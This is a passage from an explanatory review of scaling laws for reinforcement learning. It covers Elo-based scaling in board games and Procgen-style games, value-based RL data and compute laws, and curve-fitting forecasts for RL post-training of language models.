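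*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found such a line in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The agents trained with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself and uses a network to guide a search through possible moves. Jones found that an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games, which corresponds to an α of 1. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) estimated from Jones's results that α was closer to 1.3, or about 520 Elo points for ten times the compute.

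Jones also found that the performance achievable with a fixed amount of compute fell predictably as the board grew. Researchers can therefore extrapolate from small boards to large ones as well as from small models to large ones.

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on two other games, Connect Four and Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. Neumann and Gros repeated each run with six seeds and rated 1,326 agents in one game and 714 in the other. When agents trained long enough that compute was no longer the limit, strength grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. With the best agent size for each compute budget, strength grew as compute to the power 0.55 in both games. An agent trained with twice the compute of its opponent would therefore win about 59 percent of the time, and one with ten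 times the compute about 78 percent.

The best model size follows from these two laws. If strength grows as *N*^0.88 and also as *C*^0.55, then *N* must grow as *C*^(0.55/0.88), or about *C*^0.62. The sizes of the best agents fitted this exponent well. The fit was also good in Pentago, where the corresponding exponent is 0.63.

The straight line ended when the agents got close to perfect play. Neumann and Gros could tell because a program can play Connect Four perfectly, and the agents beyond the end of the line were within about 10 Elo points of that program. In a game that nobody has solved, a forecaster wouldn't know the highest possible rating.

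Loss was a poor substitute for Elo. Neumann and Gros used the perfect player to label a test set of Connect Four positions with the correct result and the best moves. As the networks grew, their error in predicting the result fell slightly and then rose, even though the agents were playing better. This may be partly because Neumann and Gros built the test positions from random moves, so the positions could be unlike the ones good players reach.

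### When larger networks played worse

In Oware, a game in which players capture seeds from pits, Elo rose steadily with network size until the largest networks, which did worse than medium-sized ones. In 2022, Neumann and Gros suspected that the cause was how they had presented the board to the network, as counts of seeds instead of a grid of zeros and ones.

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found the same reversal in Checkers and proposed a different cause. In both Oware and Checkers, pieces leave the board until few remain, so very different games often end in the same nearly empty positions, which become some of the most common in the training data. In Oware, larger networks got better at judging late positions but worse at early ones. The largest network's error on early positions fell at first but rose again towards the end of training, which suggests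 that it had learned something about openings and then lost it.

That is a bad trade-off for a player, because the opening is where AlphaZero most needs a good network. Near the end of a game, few moves remain, and its search can find the best one even with a poor network.

The agents hadn't reached perfect play either, since Oware agents trained with different settings achieved higher scores. But the explanation is still tentative. Neumann and Gros found the pattern harder to see in Checkers, and they say that removing late positions from training would not fully solve the problem in Oware. A forecaster could not have predicted the problem from the smaller networks' Elo scores, but might have predicted it from the rules of the game. In Connect Four and Pentago, where the scaling lines continued to fit, players fill the board instead of emptying it.

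### Elo for games with one player

StarPilot and Craftax have no opponent, so Zheng and colleagues made the agents compete on score. They set aside 1,024 instances of each game for testing and had every agent play all of them. For each pair of agents, every instance counted as a match, which the agent with the higher return won. A tie counted as half a win for each. They then fitted Elo scores to the win rates of all the pairs and subtracted the Elo score of an agent that acts at random. If one agent outscores another on 60 percent of the instances, for example, that result alone implies a difference of about 70 Elo points.

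The rating depends only on the order of the agents' returns, so the sizes of the rewards matter much less. In StarPilot, a bonus of 10 for surviving a level counts no more than a bonus of 1 if the surviving agent would have scored higher either way. This removes much of the unevenness in mean return, but it also discards useful information, because an agent that beats another by one point on every instance gets the same rating as one that beats it by fifty.

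Elo also assumes that agents can be put in a single order of strength, which Neumann and Gros note isn't always true. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, play three worlds. A scores 3, 1 and 2, B scores 2, 3 and 1, and C scores 1, 2 and 3. A beats B in two of the three worlds, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. Elo would give all three the same rating and predict an even split between each pair, instead of two to one.

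### Predicting a larger run

Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this version of Elo to test a complete scaling prediction. They trained their agents with A2C, an algorithm that learns a policy and an estimate of the return that policy will get.

They first tuned the batch size, which is the number of game steps in each update, and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network. At each of seven budgets from 10^14 to 10^17 operations, they tried 49 combinations on four model sizes. Results vary so much between seeds that the combination that scores highest is often not the best one. So they resampled the seeds 1,000 times, recorded the highest-scoring combination each time, and fitted a power law to all the recorded combinations.

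For each tenfold increase in compute, the best batch size grew by a factor of about 2.5 in StarPilot and 1.8 in Craftax. The best learning rate changed little. To check these scaling laws, Zheng and colleagues fitted them to compute budgets up to 10^16 and used them to choose the settings for 10^17. In StarPilot, the chosen settings gave a mean return of 32.0, compared with 32.3 for the best settings in the search. In Craftax, the figures were 63.5 and 64.8.

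Next, Zheng and colleagues compared models of different sizes at equal compute, using the settings from the first step. They measured size as the number of operations the model uses per frame. With a given amount of compute, a small model can train on many frames but can't learn as much from them, while a large model can train on only a few. Elo is therefore highest at an intermediate size, which they located by fitting a parabola.

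The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.44 in StarPilot and 0.43 in Craftax. Both exponents are near the bottom of the range that Hilton and colleagues found in Procgen and not far from the 0.50 for language models. Zheng and colleagues did separate runs for each compute budget and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of each run, which avoids one likely source of error in the earlier exponents.

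They used budgets between 10^15 and 10^17 to predict the best model size at 10^18. For StarPilot, the predicted size was 31 percent too large, but a model of that size was only 8 Elo points worse than the best. For Craftax, the predicted size was 3 percent too large, yet that model was 25 points worse. Such a small error in size can hardly explain a 25-point gap, so noise in the runs probably accounts for most of it.

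They then fitted a straight line to the best Elo at the same five budgets. For Craftax it was

$$\text{Elo} = 223.86 \,\log_{10} C - 1987$$

With unrounded constants, this gives 2,043 at 10^18 operations and 2,267 at 10^19. At 10^18, Zheng and colleagues trained models of many sizes and compared the prediction with the best result. At 10^19, they trained only the size that their laws recommended, as a laboratory would for an expensive run, although they still had enough compute for ten seeds.

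| Game | Compute | Predicted Elo | Observed Elo | Error in Elo | Error in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10^18 | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | +40.8 | +5.8 points |
| Craftax | 10^18 | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | −44.5 | −6.4 points |
| StarPilot | 10^19 | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | +80.2 | +11.3 points |
| Craftax | 10^19 | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | +80.9 | +11.4 points |

The last column shows how an agent with the predicted Elo would do against the agent that Zheng and colleagues actually got. For Craftax at 10^19, it would win

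$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-80.9/400}} \approx 0.614$$

or 61.4 percent of the time, which is 11.4 percentage points more than an even match.

These predictions are good for such a long extrapolation, but the error looks larger when measured in compute. The Craftax line reaches the observed score of 2,185.9 at about 4.4×10^18 operations, less than half the compute the run used. The last tenfold increase in compute also raised scores less than predicted. In Craftax, the best agent at 10^19 operations scored only 98 points more than the best at 10^18, while the line predicted a gain of 224. In StarPilot, the gain was 202 points instead of the predicted 241.

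Both larger runs may have fallen short because the curves are starting to flatten, or because the settings were slightly wrong. The line describes the best performance at each budget, and imperfect settings can only make a run fall below it. At 10^19, Zheng and colleagues extrapolated the settings and model size over two powers of ten and tried no alternatives. With one run size in each game, nobody can tell the two explanations apart. The errors at 10^18 went in opposite directions, so they were no sign that both larger runs would fall short.

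The Craftax agent set a record with 54.0 percent of the maximum reward, compared with 20.6 percent for the best earlier published agent. It was trained on 135 billion frames, and the earlier agent on 4 billion. But nobody could have predicted the 54 percent from the Elo line. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Elo measures an agent relative to the other agents they tested and has no direct meaning in terms of the task. To predict a return, they would need another curve that converts Elo to return, and that curve could have all the unevenness they were trying to avoid.

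Zheng and colleagues also tried predicting mean return directly, by fitting a straight line against the logarithm of compute. In StarPilot the line fitted the small runs well but predicted the larger run much less accurately than Elo did. In Craftax it didn't fit even the small runs, and they call the error at 10^18 huge but don't give a figure. This is strong evidence against using a straight line for return. A curve that levels off, like the ones researchers have fitted to language model agents, might have done better.

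### How a smaller model overtook a larger one

The rule that the best model size grows with compute did not hold in one part of the Craftax experiment. Of the two model sizes Zheng and colleagues compared, the larger performed better at 10^14 operations, worse at 3×10^14, and better again at 10^15.

They think the game's layout caused this. On most floors of Craftax, the agent has to defeat at least eight enemies to open the way to the next. On the first floor, the door to the dungeon is always open, but it is surrounded by stone inside a mountain. Fighting earns reward and is easier to learn than reaching the door, so the agent learns to fight first.

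Up to 10^14 operations, agents of both sizes rarely entered the dungeon and improved mainly by fighting better. By 3×10^14, they had learned to enter the dungeon but had stopped fighting on the way. Because the agents were replacing one skill with another instead of keeping both, a larger network had little advantage. The smaller model used less compute per frame, so it trained on more frames for the same total compute and did better.

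Zheng and colleagues connect this to a problem that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues described in *Ray Interference* (2019). Because an agent produces its own training data, getting better at one thing can leave it with less data about others, so one source of reward can suppress learning from another. According to Schaul and colleagues, the agent may then go through a series of plateaus and in effect learn one thing at a time, even when learning several at once would be better.

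The explanation fits the evidence, since the agents' success at defeating enemies fell while their success at entering the dungeon rose. But Zheng and colleagues present it as a conjecture and didn't test it, for instance by keeping the dungeon door closed until the agent had won some fights.

If they are right, a scaling law depends on the game's layout, its rewards and the learning algorithm together. An algorithm that learned to enter the dungeon without giving up fighting might show no reversal. Zheng and colleagues therefore doubt that a single law can hold for every environment. Their results show that a law can still be useful within one environment, since the best size in Craftax followed the predicted trend from 10^15 to 10^18.

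The reversal was easy to handle because it appeared at a small budget. Zheng and colleagues left the budget of 10^14 out of their Craftax fits, which they could do because they had larger runs to compare it with. A researcher whose largest run was 3×10^14 would have concluded that smaller models were better. Researchers would also miss a similar change of skill if it happened just beyond the largest of their small runs.

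### Predicting how much data and compute a score requires

Another family of methods learns values instead of adjusting a policy directly. The agent estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the return it can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and then favours actions with high estimates. After each step it compares its estimate with a target made from the reward it received and its own estimate for the next state:

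$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

Here *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action, and γ is the discount factor. Because the network helps produce its own targets, its errors can compound, and many researchers believed these methods would not scale predictably.

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, challenged that belief with 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk. Value-based agents can store their experience and learn from it repeatedly, so researchers can choose the number of updates per step of new data. This number, σ, is the updates-to-data ratio. Rybkin and colleagues picked a target return *J* and asked how many steps of data an agent needs to reach it. They found

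$$D_J(\sigma) \approx D_J^{\min} + \frac{A_J}{\sigma^{\alpha_J}}$$

where *D*ᴶ^min is the least data that would do, however often the agent reused it. Suppose that this minimum is 200,000 steps, that the second term adds another 200,000 at σ = 1, and that α is 0.5. At σ = 4 the second term halves, so the agent needs 300,000 steps instead of 400,000. But it now makes 1.2 million updates instead of 400,000. It has saved a quarter of the data by tripling the number of updates, which is worthwhile for a real robot but probably not for a fast simulator.

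The agents also needed different settings at different values of σ. Reusing data more often increases the risk of overfitting to old experience and can leave the network less able to learn later. Rybkin and colleagues found that smaller batches and lower learning rates counteracted these effects, and that the best batch size and learning rate each fell as a power of σ.

To plan larger runs, they combined compute and data into one budget and found the best σ for each budget size. The best σ also followed a power law. A fit that excluded the two largest budgets predicted good values of σ for them. They didn't vary model size, and they leave a wider range of compute to future work.

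Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, added model size by giving the formula another term:

$$D_J(\sigma, N) \approx D_J^{\min} + \frac{A_J}{\sigma^{\alpha_J}} + \frac{B_J}{N^{\beta_J}}$$

On average over four tasks, the formula mispredicted the data required by 10.0 percent for combinations of σ and *N* used in the fit, 14.9 percent for new combinations inside the range, and 18.0 percent for combinations outside it.

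Fu and colleagues also found that small models can't make good use of large batches. A larger batch makes each update more accurate, and it reduced the error on the training data at every model size. In small networks, though, it increased the error on steps held back for testing. Fu and colleagues suspected that this was because small networks produce poor targets, and more accurate updates fit those targets more closely. To check, they trained a second network only to match the main network's targets, with no influence on the agent. Even a large second network did badly on the held-back steps when the main network was small, while a small one could do well when the main network was large.

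Settings tuned on small models may not suit a large one. At the highest value of σ, the best batch size varied about 40-fold across model sizes. Moderate errors did limited harm, since a batch 1.5 to 2 times the predicted best size required 16 percent more data. Putting all the extra compute into model size required 11 percent more data than dividing it as the formula recommended, and putting it all into extra updates required 26 percent more. Fu and colleagues suggest a larger model with slightly more updates as a starting point, although the best division varied between tasks.

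These laws have the same limit as intrinsic performance. The constants in both formulas depend on the target return, so a researcher can only fit them for a return that some small run has reached. A researcher can use the laws to decide how to divide a larger budget among data, updates and model size. Fu and colleagues expect a well-behaved agent to score higher as its budget grows, but they treat the relation between budget and return as unknown.

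## Extrapolating reinforcement learning on language models

Researchers who train a language model with reinforcement learning usually measure its pass rate, which can't exceed 100 percent and so must level off eventually. In tests on mathematics problems, curves fitted to the first part of a training run have predicted the rest of it well. Each forecast applies only to the model, dataset and training recipe it was fitted to. Forecasts are also much more reliable once the pass rate has begun to level off, because while it is still climbing steeply it is hard to tell how high it will go.

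### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The model could write about 12,000 tokens of reasoning before its solution, and a program checked the final answer. It made 16 attempts at each problem. The researchers kept 1,000 problems from the same collection out of training. Every 100 training steps, they measured the model's average pass rate on these problems, and they fitted this curve to the results:

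$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

*C* is the training compute in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). *R*₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, and *A* is the asymptote, the pass rate the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. *C*_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. *B* is the steepness of the curve. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the gain requires multiplying the compute by 81 when *B* is 1 and by 9 when *B* is 2.

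On a logarithmic compute axis, the curve is S-shaped. It starts slowly, climbs through the midpoint and levels off at *A*. Well beyond the midpoint, it nearly matches the power law researchers use for pre-training, *A* − *D*/*C*^*B*, where *D* is a constant. But the power law has no slow start, so it can only fit the later part of a run, where there are few measurements.

This made a large difference in the longest run, which levelled off near 0.65. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the asymptote was 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the asymptote to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 from both starting points.

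Khatri and colleagues usually left out the first 1,500 hours, roughly one pass through the training problems, because scores rise quickly then and don't yet follow the curve. Including those hours didn't change the estimated asymptote in the longest run, but less stable recipes were more sensitive to early irregularities.

### The test at 100,000 GPU-hours

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues first compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, then combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested variants of it for 16,000 GPU-hours each. For the largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with the 8-billion-parameter model and continued training to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the prediction. They also trained Scout, a larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. A curve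 fitted to its first 16,000 GPU-hours matched its scores up to 45,000.

These runs are long. For comparison, Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 hours on a different type of processor to train R1-Zero, one of the first openly documented reasoning models. But the forecasts were easier than the amount of compute suggests. The curve fitted to the longest run has a midpoint of 10,909 hours and a steepness of 1.70, so the model had already made 93 percent of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and 98 percent by 100,000 hours. The last 50,000 hours therefore added at most about 3 percentage points to the pass rate, and a forecast of no further improvement would also have been close. The Scout test was somewhat harder, since the model went from 90 to 98 percent of its gain.

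The tests are good evidence that the S-shaped curve can predict where performance will level off once the model has made most of its gain, which the power law failed to do on the same data. They provide less evidence about forecasts made from the steep part of the curve. They also differ from the tests in StarPilot and Craftax, in which Zheng and colleagues used small runs to predict separate runs with a hundred times the compute. Here the forecast was for a later part of the same run, so it didn't have to allow for a different random seed or new settings.

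To measure how much results vary by chance, Khatri and colleagues trained three models with the same recipe. The fitted asymptotes were all within 0.015 of their central value, so they adopted a margin of error of 0.02. Two recipes with asymptotes of 0.60 and 0.61 may therefore be equally good. Three runs is a small sample for estimating this margin, which covers only variation between runs of the same recipe. It doesn't include the error from choosing the wrong type of curve, which was 0.35 for the power law.

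### How the recipe moves the ceiling

The asymptote depends on how researchers train the model as well as on what the model can learn. The clearest example is a problem with numerical precision. In large training runs, one set of processors generates the model's attempts and another calculates the updates. Both use the same network, but they run different software, so rounding errors give the same token slightly different probabilities. The training algorithm uses the ratio of these probabilities to correct for the attempts coming from a slightly older version of the policy, so errors in the ratio distort the updates.

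Khatri and colleagues reduced rounding errors by calculating the network's last layer with 32-bit numbers. This raised the fitted asymptote of their early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61 on the same model and problems. A forecaster who had extrapolated from the original recipe would have estimated an asymptote 9 percentage points too low for a laboratory that later made this change.

The fix had much less effect in the finished recipe, ScaleRL. When Khatri and colleagues removed it, the 8-billion-parameter model reached about the same asymptote, although Scout did worse. They also reversed other design choices one at a time, and most of these variants reached the same asymptote to within the margin of error, differing mainly in how quickly they got there. Forecasters therefore can't simply add the benefit of a design choice in one recipe to the forecast for another.

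Some changes raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. The table gives the fitted values for four runs, and the last column is calculated from those values. The batch size is the number of attempts used in each update.

| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness | Asymptote | Share of gain made by 4,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, batch of 768 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 70% |
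| Longer attempts, up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 | 12% |
| Batch of 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 15% |
| Scout, the larger model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 | 48% |

At 4,000 hours, the standard recipe is well ahead of the versions with longer attempts and larger batches, but both eventually overtake it. A laboratory that picked the leader at that point would choose the recipe with the lowest asymptote in the table. Khatri and colleagues recommend comparing estimated asymptotes instead of early scores. But the two slower versions don't reach their midpoints until about 11,000 hours, so a 4,000-hour run would cover only the beginning of their curves.

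The forecast also assumes that training stays stable. The formula's curve can only rise towards *A*, so it can't describe a run that gets worse. One of the recipes Khatri and colleagues tested became unstable after about 6,000 hours, as more attempts reached the length limit before giving an answer. When the limit cut off 10 to 15 percent of attempts, performance typically fell and didn't recover without intervention. In the ScaleRL runs with the smaller model, the share of attempts cut off stayed below 5 percent for most of training. Researchers can monitor this share during a run and stop relying on the curve if it rises.

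The curve also does not predict scores on other tests. In runs with small batches, the pass rate on the reserved problems kept improving after scores on outside benchmarks had stopped rising. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and programming together, and performance on each subject followed its own predictable curve. They describe this result as preliminary and suggest testing other mixtures of tasks.

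### Why a straight line can look just as good

Many laboratories can't afford to train until the score levels off. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, argue that without such long runs, nobody can estimate the ceiling reliably. They use a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + b\,\log_{10}(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

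*R*_ref is the score at a chosen amount of compute, *C*_ref, and *b* is the gain from every tenfold increase. The line approximates the S-shaped curve before it levels off. At the midpoint, the slope of that curve per unit of the natural logarithm is

$$\frac{(A - R_0)\,B}{4}$$

so the slope there depends on the total gain multiplied by the steepness. A high ceiling with a gentle climb can give almost the same slope as a low ceiling with a steep one, and scores from around the midpoint can hardly tell them apart.

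In an invented example, a model starts with a pass rate of 0.20 and follows an S-shaped curve with an asymptote of 0.61, a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.5. Its developers stop training at 8,000 GPU-hours and fit a straight line to the scores from 2,000 hours onwards. A colleague fits a different S-shaped curve, with an asymptote of 0.80, a midpoint of 7,600 hours and a steepness of 1.1.

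| GPU-hours | True curve, ceiling 0.61 | Colleague's curve, ceiling 0.80 | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 4,000 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 8,000 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 16,000 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 32,000 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Between 2,000 and 8,000 hours, both alternatives stay within one percentage point of the true curve, a gap that ordinary noise in the scores could easily hide. At 100,000 hours, the straight line is too high by 25 points and the colleague's curve by 16. The straight line would pass 100 percent at about 270,000 hours, which is impossible for a pass rate.

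More frequent measurements between 2,000 and 8,000 hours would help only if they were extremely precise. Training for longer is more informative, because the true curve is 4 points below the line at 16,000 hours and 11 points below at 32,000.

### Testing both forms on the same runs

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with the straight line in two training runs. Both runs started from the same 14-billion-parameter language model. One used 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other added 5,000 programming problems. The researchers fitted the curve and the line to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point each run had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200. They tested the models at intervals on three sets of mathematics problems, a programming benchmark and a planning benchmark.

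Over the first 200 steps, the straight line and the S-shaped curve were often almost indistinguishable. Afterwards, the mathematics run stayed closer to the line. The run with programming problems levelled off. The curve predicted that run better on the mathematics and planning benchmarks and on the average score, while the line increasingly overestimated the results.

Forecasts were reliable in mathematics up to about twice the fitted compute, but less so in programming and planning. The average across the five benchmarks was also smoother than some of the individual scores, so a forecast can be good for the average but poor for the one task a user cares about.

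The different results don't prove that adding programming problems makes a model level off sooner, because Cheng and colleagues extended only one run of each kind and attribute part of the variation to noisy training. A second pair might have favoured the opposite form in each case. Since the two forms usually differ little at twice the compute, the test is also weak evidence of which would be better at ten times the compute.

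The fitted ceilings were much less reliable than the short forecasts. After training on mathematics alone, the model passed 35 percent of the programming benchmark at step 200. The S-shaped curve fitted to that benchmark had a ceiling of 100 percent, the highest value the fitting program allowed, and a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours, although the run had used only a few thousand.

Even the unit used to measure compute could change the estimated ceiling. For the run that included programming problems, Cheng and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 48.5 percent on the same benchmark when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0 percent when they counted training steps, using the same scores both times. The model had already scored 36.7 percent by step 200, so the first estimate implied that it could gain about 12 more points and the second that it could gain only about one.

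Cheng and colleagues also offer a theory of why both forms fit. In their mathematical model, a language model first chooses a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes useful strategies more likely. If the language model's skill at carrying them out stays fixed and training uses a single problem, both forms closely approximate how the score rises over a limited range of compute. The bounds on the error are proportional to the square of the range's width. The theory can therefore explain why researchers find that both forms fit well, but it doesn't justify extending either form far beyond the data.

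Meta's April 2026 post introducing its model Muse Spark reported, according to Cheng and colleagues, that training scores rose in a straight line against the logarithm of reinforcement learning steps. An S-shaped curve also looks nearly straight around its midpoint, so the line doesn't show that the gains will continue at that rate. Training scores are also easier to improve than scores on new problems.

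Measuring training in steps rather than GPU-hours can also make progress look faster, because a model that writes longer and longer answers uses more compute per step. In the mathematics run by Cheng and colleagues, the straight line for one competition test rose by 5.4 points per doubling of steps but only 3.9 points per doubling of GPU-hours. Anyone who used the first figure to plan a compute budget would overestimate the improvement.

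### Predicting a larger model

All these forecasts concern a model that researchers have already begun to train. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tried to predict how a larger model would respond. They trained models from the Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 500 others. They measured the failure rate *L*, which is one minus the pass rate, and fitted

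$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

*N* is the number of parameters. The learning efficiency *k* determines how quickly the failure rate falls as compute grows, and *E* sets the height of the line for each model. If *k* were 0.1, ten times the compute would cut the failure rate by about a fifth, for example from 60 percent to 48 percent. *K*_max is the greatest possible efficiency, and a model with *N*₀ parameters has half that efficiency.

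Tan and colleagues predicted the learning efficiency of the 72-billion-parameter model using only the models with up to 32 billion parameters, and its results closely matched the prediction. A forecaster also needs *E* for the new model to turn that efficiency into a score. Larger models learned more from the same compute, but the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the largest one because each step used less compute, so it could take more steps.

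The formula also fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. However, the largest Llama model reached a pass rate of about 50 percent, compared with 59 percent for the largest Qwen model, which is almost the same size. A forecast for one family that used the other's constants would have been wrong by several percentage points.

This law predicts that the failure rate approaches zero as compute grows, whereas the curve from Khatri and colleagues has a ceiling below 100 percent success. The difference may not matter during the fast part of training, which Tan and colleagues mostly studied, but Khatri and colleagues' longest run levelled off with about 35 percent of attempts still failing. The law therefore seems best suited to comparing models of different sizes at moderate compute budgets.

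A longer run may also need to reuse the same problems more often. Tan and colleagues tested this by fixing the total number of training examples and reducing the number of different problems. Using each problem up to 25 times made no significant difference to a 7-billion-parameter model, but at 100 times the model began to overfit. A forecast based on fresh problems could therefore fail if the longer run repeats its problems that often.

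### Predicting results from pre-training

Shen and colleagues asked whether they could predict from a model's pre-training what reinforcement learning would add. Varying both stages is too expensive with ordinary language models, so they built a smaller version of the process in chess. They pre-trained networks with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A network received a reward of 1 if it found every correct move in a puzzle and 0 otherwise.

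Across 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, pre-training loss was a good predictor of the puzzle score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Networks pre-trained on more games also improved faster. The slope *b* of the straight line rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of pre-training tokens grew by a constant factor. A researcher who measured the slope on a lightly pre-trained network would therefore underestimate how much a network with more pre-training could gain.

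Shen and colleagues can use a scaling law for the pre-training loss to estimate the puzzle score for an untried combination of model size, pre-training data and reinforcement learning. They also used their runs to find the best way to divide a compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. With small budgets, nearly all the compute should go to pre-training, because reinforcement learning gains little from a weak starting point. As the budget grows, a larger share should go to reinforcement learning. For a network with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent.

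Pre-training loss is most likely to reflect ability when networks learn from the same source of data, as the chess networks did. Shen and colleagues checked the pattern on a language model with 1 billion parameters, comparing versions trained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Versions with more pre-training again scored higher and improved faster. This is evidence that the relationship runs in the same direction outside chess, but a test of one model size on one kind of text can't show that the same formula would work for others.

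The prediction also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Reinforcement learning steadily improved the networks' pass rate on a single attempt. But for the larger networks, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, and more pre-training was often a better use of compute. If a user can check 16 answers and keep the best one, a forecast of the single-attempt pass rate may greatly overstate the benefit of further reinforcement learning.

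### Is it cheaper to let the model think for longer?

A model can also score higher by using more compute when it answers (inference compute), for example by writing a longer chain of reasoning. Toby Ord, who argued that reinforcement learning provides little information per token, estimates that a 10-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises scores about as much as a 3-fold increase in inference compute. At that rate, matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute takes about a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

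Ord's estimate assumes that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of both training and inference compute. If they rise half as fast with training, four tenfold increases in training compute are worth two in inference compute. Both relationships would have to stay linear over a very wide range. But in the longest run by Khatri and colleagues, the fitted curve goes from 10 to 90 percent of its total gain between about 3,000 and 40,000 GPU-hours, a 13-fold increase, and a further 1,000-fold increase would add almost nothing. Ord's ratio can therefore only describe progress across successive models. Their developers also changed the data and the training recipe, and such changes can alter the score at which the curve levels off.

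Reinforcement learning compute and inference compute aren't interchangeable. Letting a model write for longer eventually stops helping, and reinforcement learning can raise the level at which performance plateaus. A model with 10,000 times less reinforcement learning might never match the better-trained one, even with 100 times the inference compute. Ord agrees that reinforcement learning makes longer reasoning useful, and thinks this accounts for most of the training's benefit. He is concerned about the cost, because a laboratory pays for training once but pays for longer answers every time somebody uses the model.

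Khatri and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they let the model write up to 32,000 tokens in training instead of about 14,000, the asymptote of its performance rose from 0.610 to 0.645. But the model needed more than four times as much training compute to reach half of its eventual improvement, and its answers could also be longer. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of better training from that of longer reasoning.

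Part of the poor return on reinforcement learning may come from the way laboratories have done it. Letting answers get longer during training can halve the slope. In the early years, adding compute was also cheaper than creating new training problems, so laboratories may have used too little data for the amount of compute. Ord's comparison implies that matching the gain from a tenfold increase in pre-training takes about 1,000 times as much reinforcement learning. One critic guesses that it takes about 30 to 100 times as much. Neither figure comes from an experiment that varied pre-training and reinforcement learning while keeping everything else fixed.

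### Tasks that take many steps

Most of this evidence comes from tasks in which a model writes one answer and a program marks it. Khatri and colleagues suggest applying their method to tasks with many steps but leave this to future work.

The chess puzzles are closer to an agent's work. After each correct move, the program plays the opponent's reply and the network has to choose again, and one wrong move ends the attempt. The straight line still fit the networks' progress over the range Shen and colleagues studied, so several steps with a single reward at the end don't by themselves make forecasting impossible. But a puzzle has a known solution and few legal moves at each step, while a software agent can run any command and may need to run hundreds.

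Shen and colleagues also left the hardest of their five difficulty levels out of the overall score, because the networks rarely solved those puzzles. Long software tasks could be similarly hard for most small models. A forecaster would then have to predict, with no curve to fit, when the first successes will appear.

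## From one task to many

An agent that trains on many kinds of task has a separate score for each, and its average score depends on how much of the test each kind makes up:

$$S = \sum_i w_i S_i$$

*S*ᵢ is the score on tasks of kind *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that kind's share of the test. An agent that passes 90 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones scores 74 percent on a test that is 80 percent easy tasks and 20 percent hard ones. The same agent scores 50 percent on a test with equal numbers of each.

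Changing the share of each kind of task in training changes the agent, because each kind gets more or less practice and one network has to hold the skills for all of them. Practice on one task can improve another skill or displace it, as when Craftax agents learned to enter the dungeon and stopped fighting. Any forecast therefore depends on the mixture of training tasks as well as model size and compute. Khatri and colleagues' joint training run on mathematics and programming gave a predictable curve for each subject, but it used only one mixture.

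### A space of generated games

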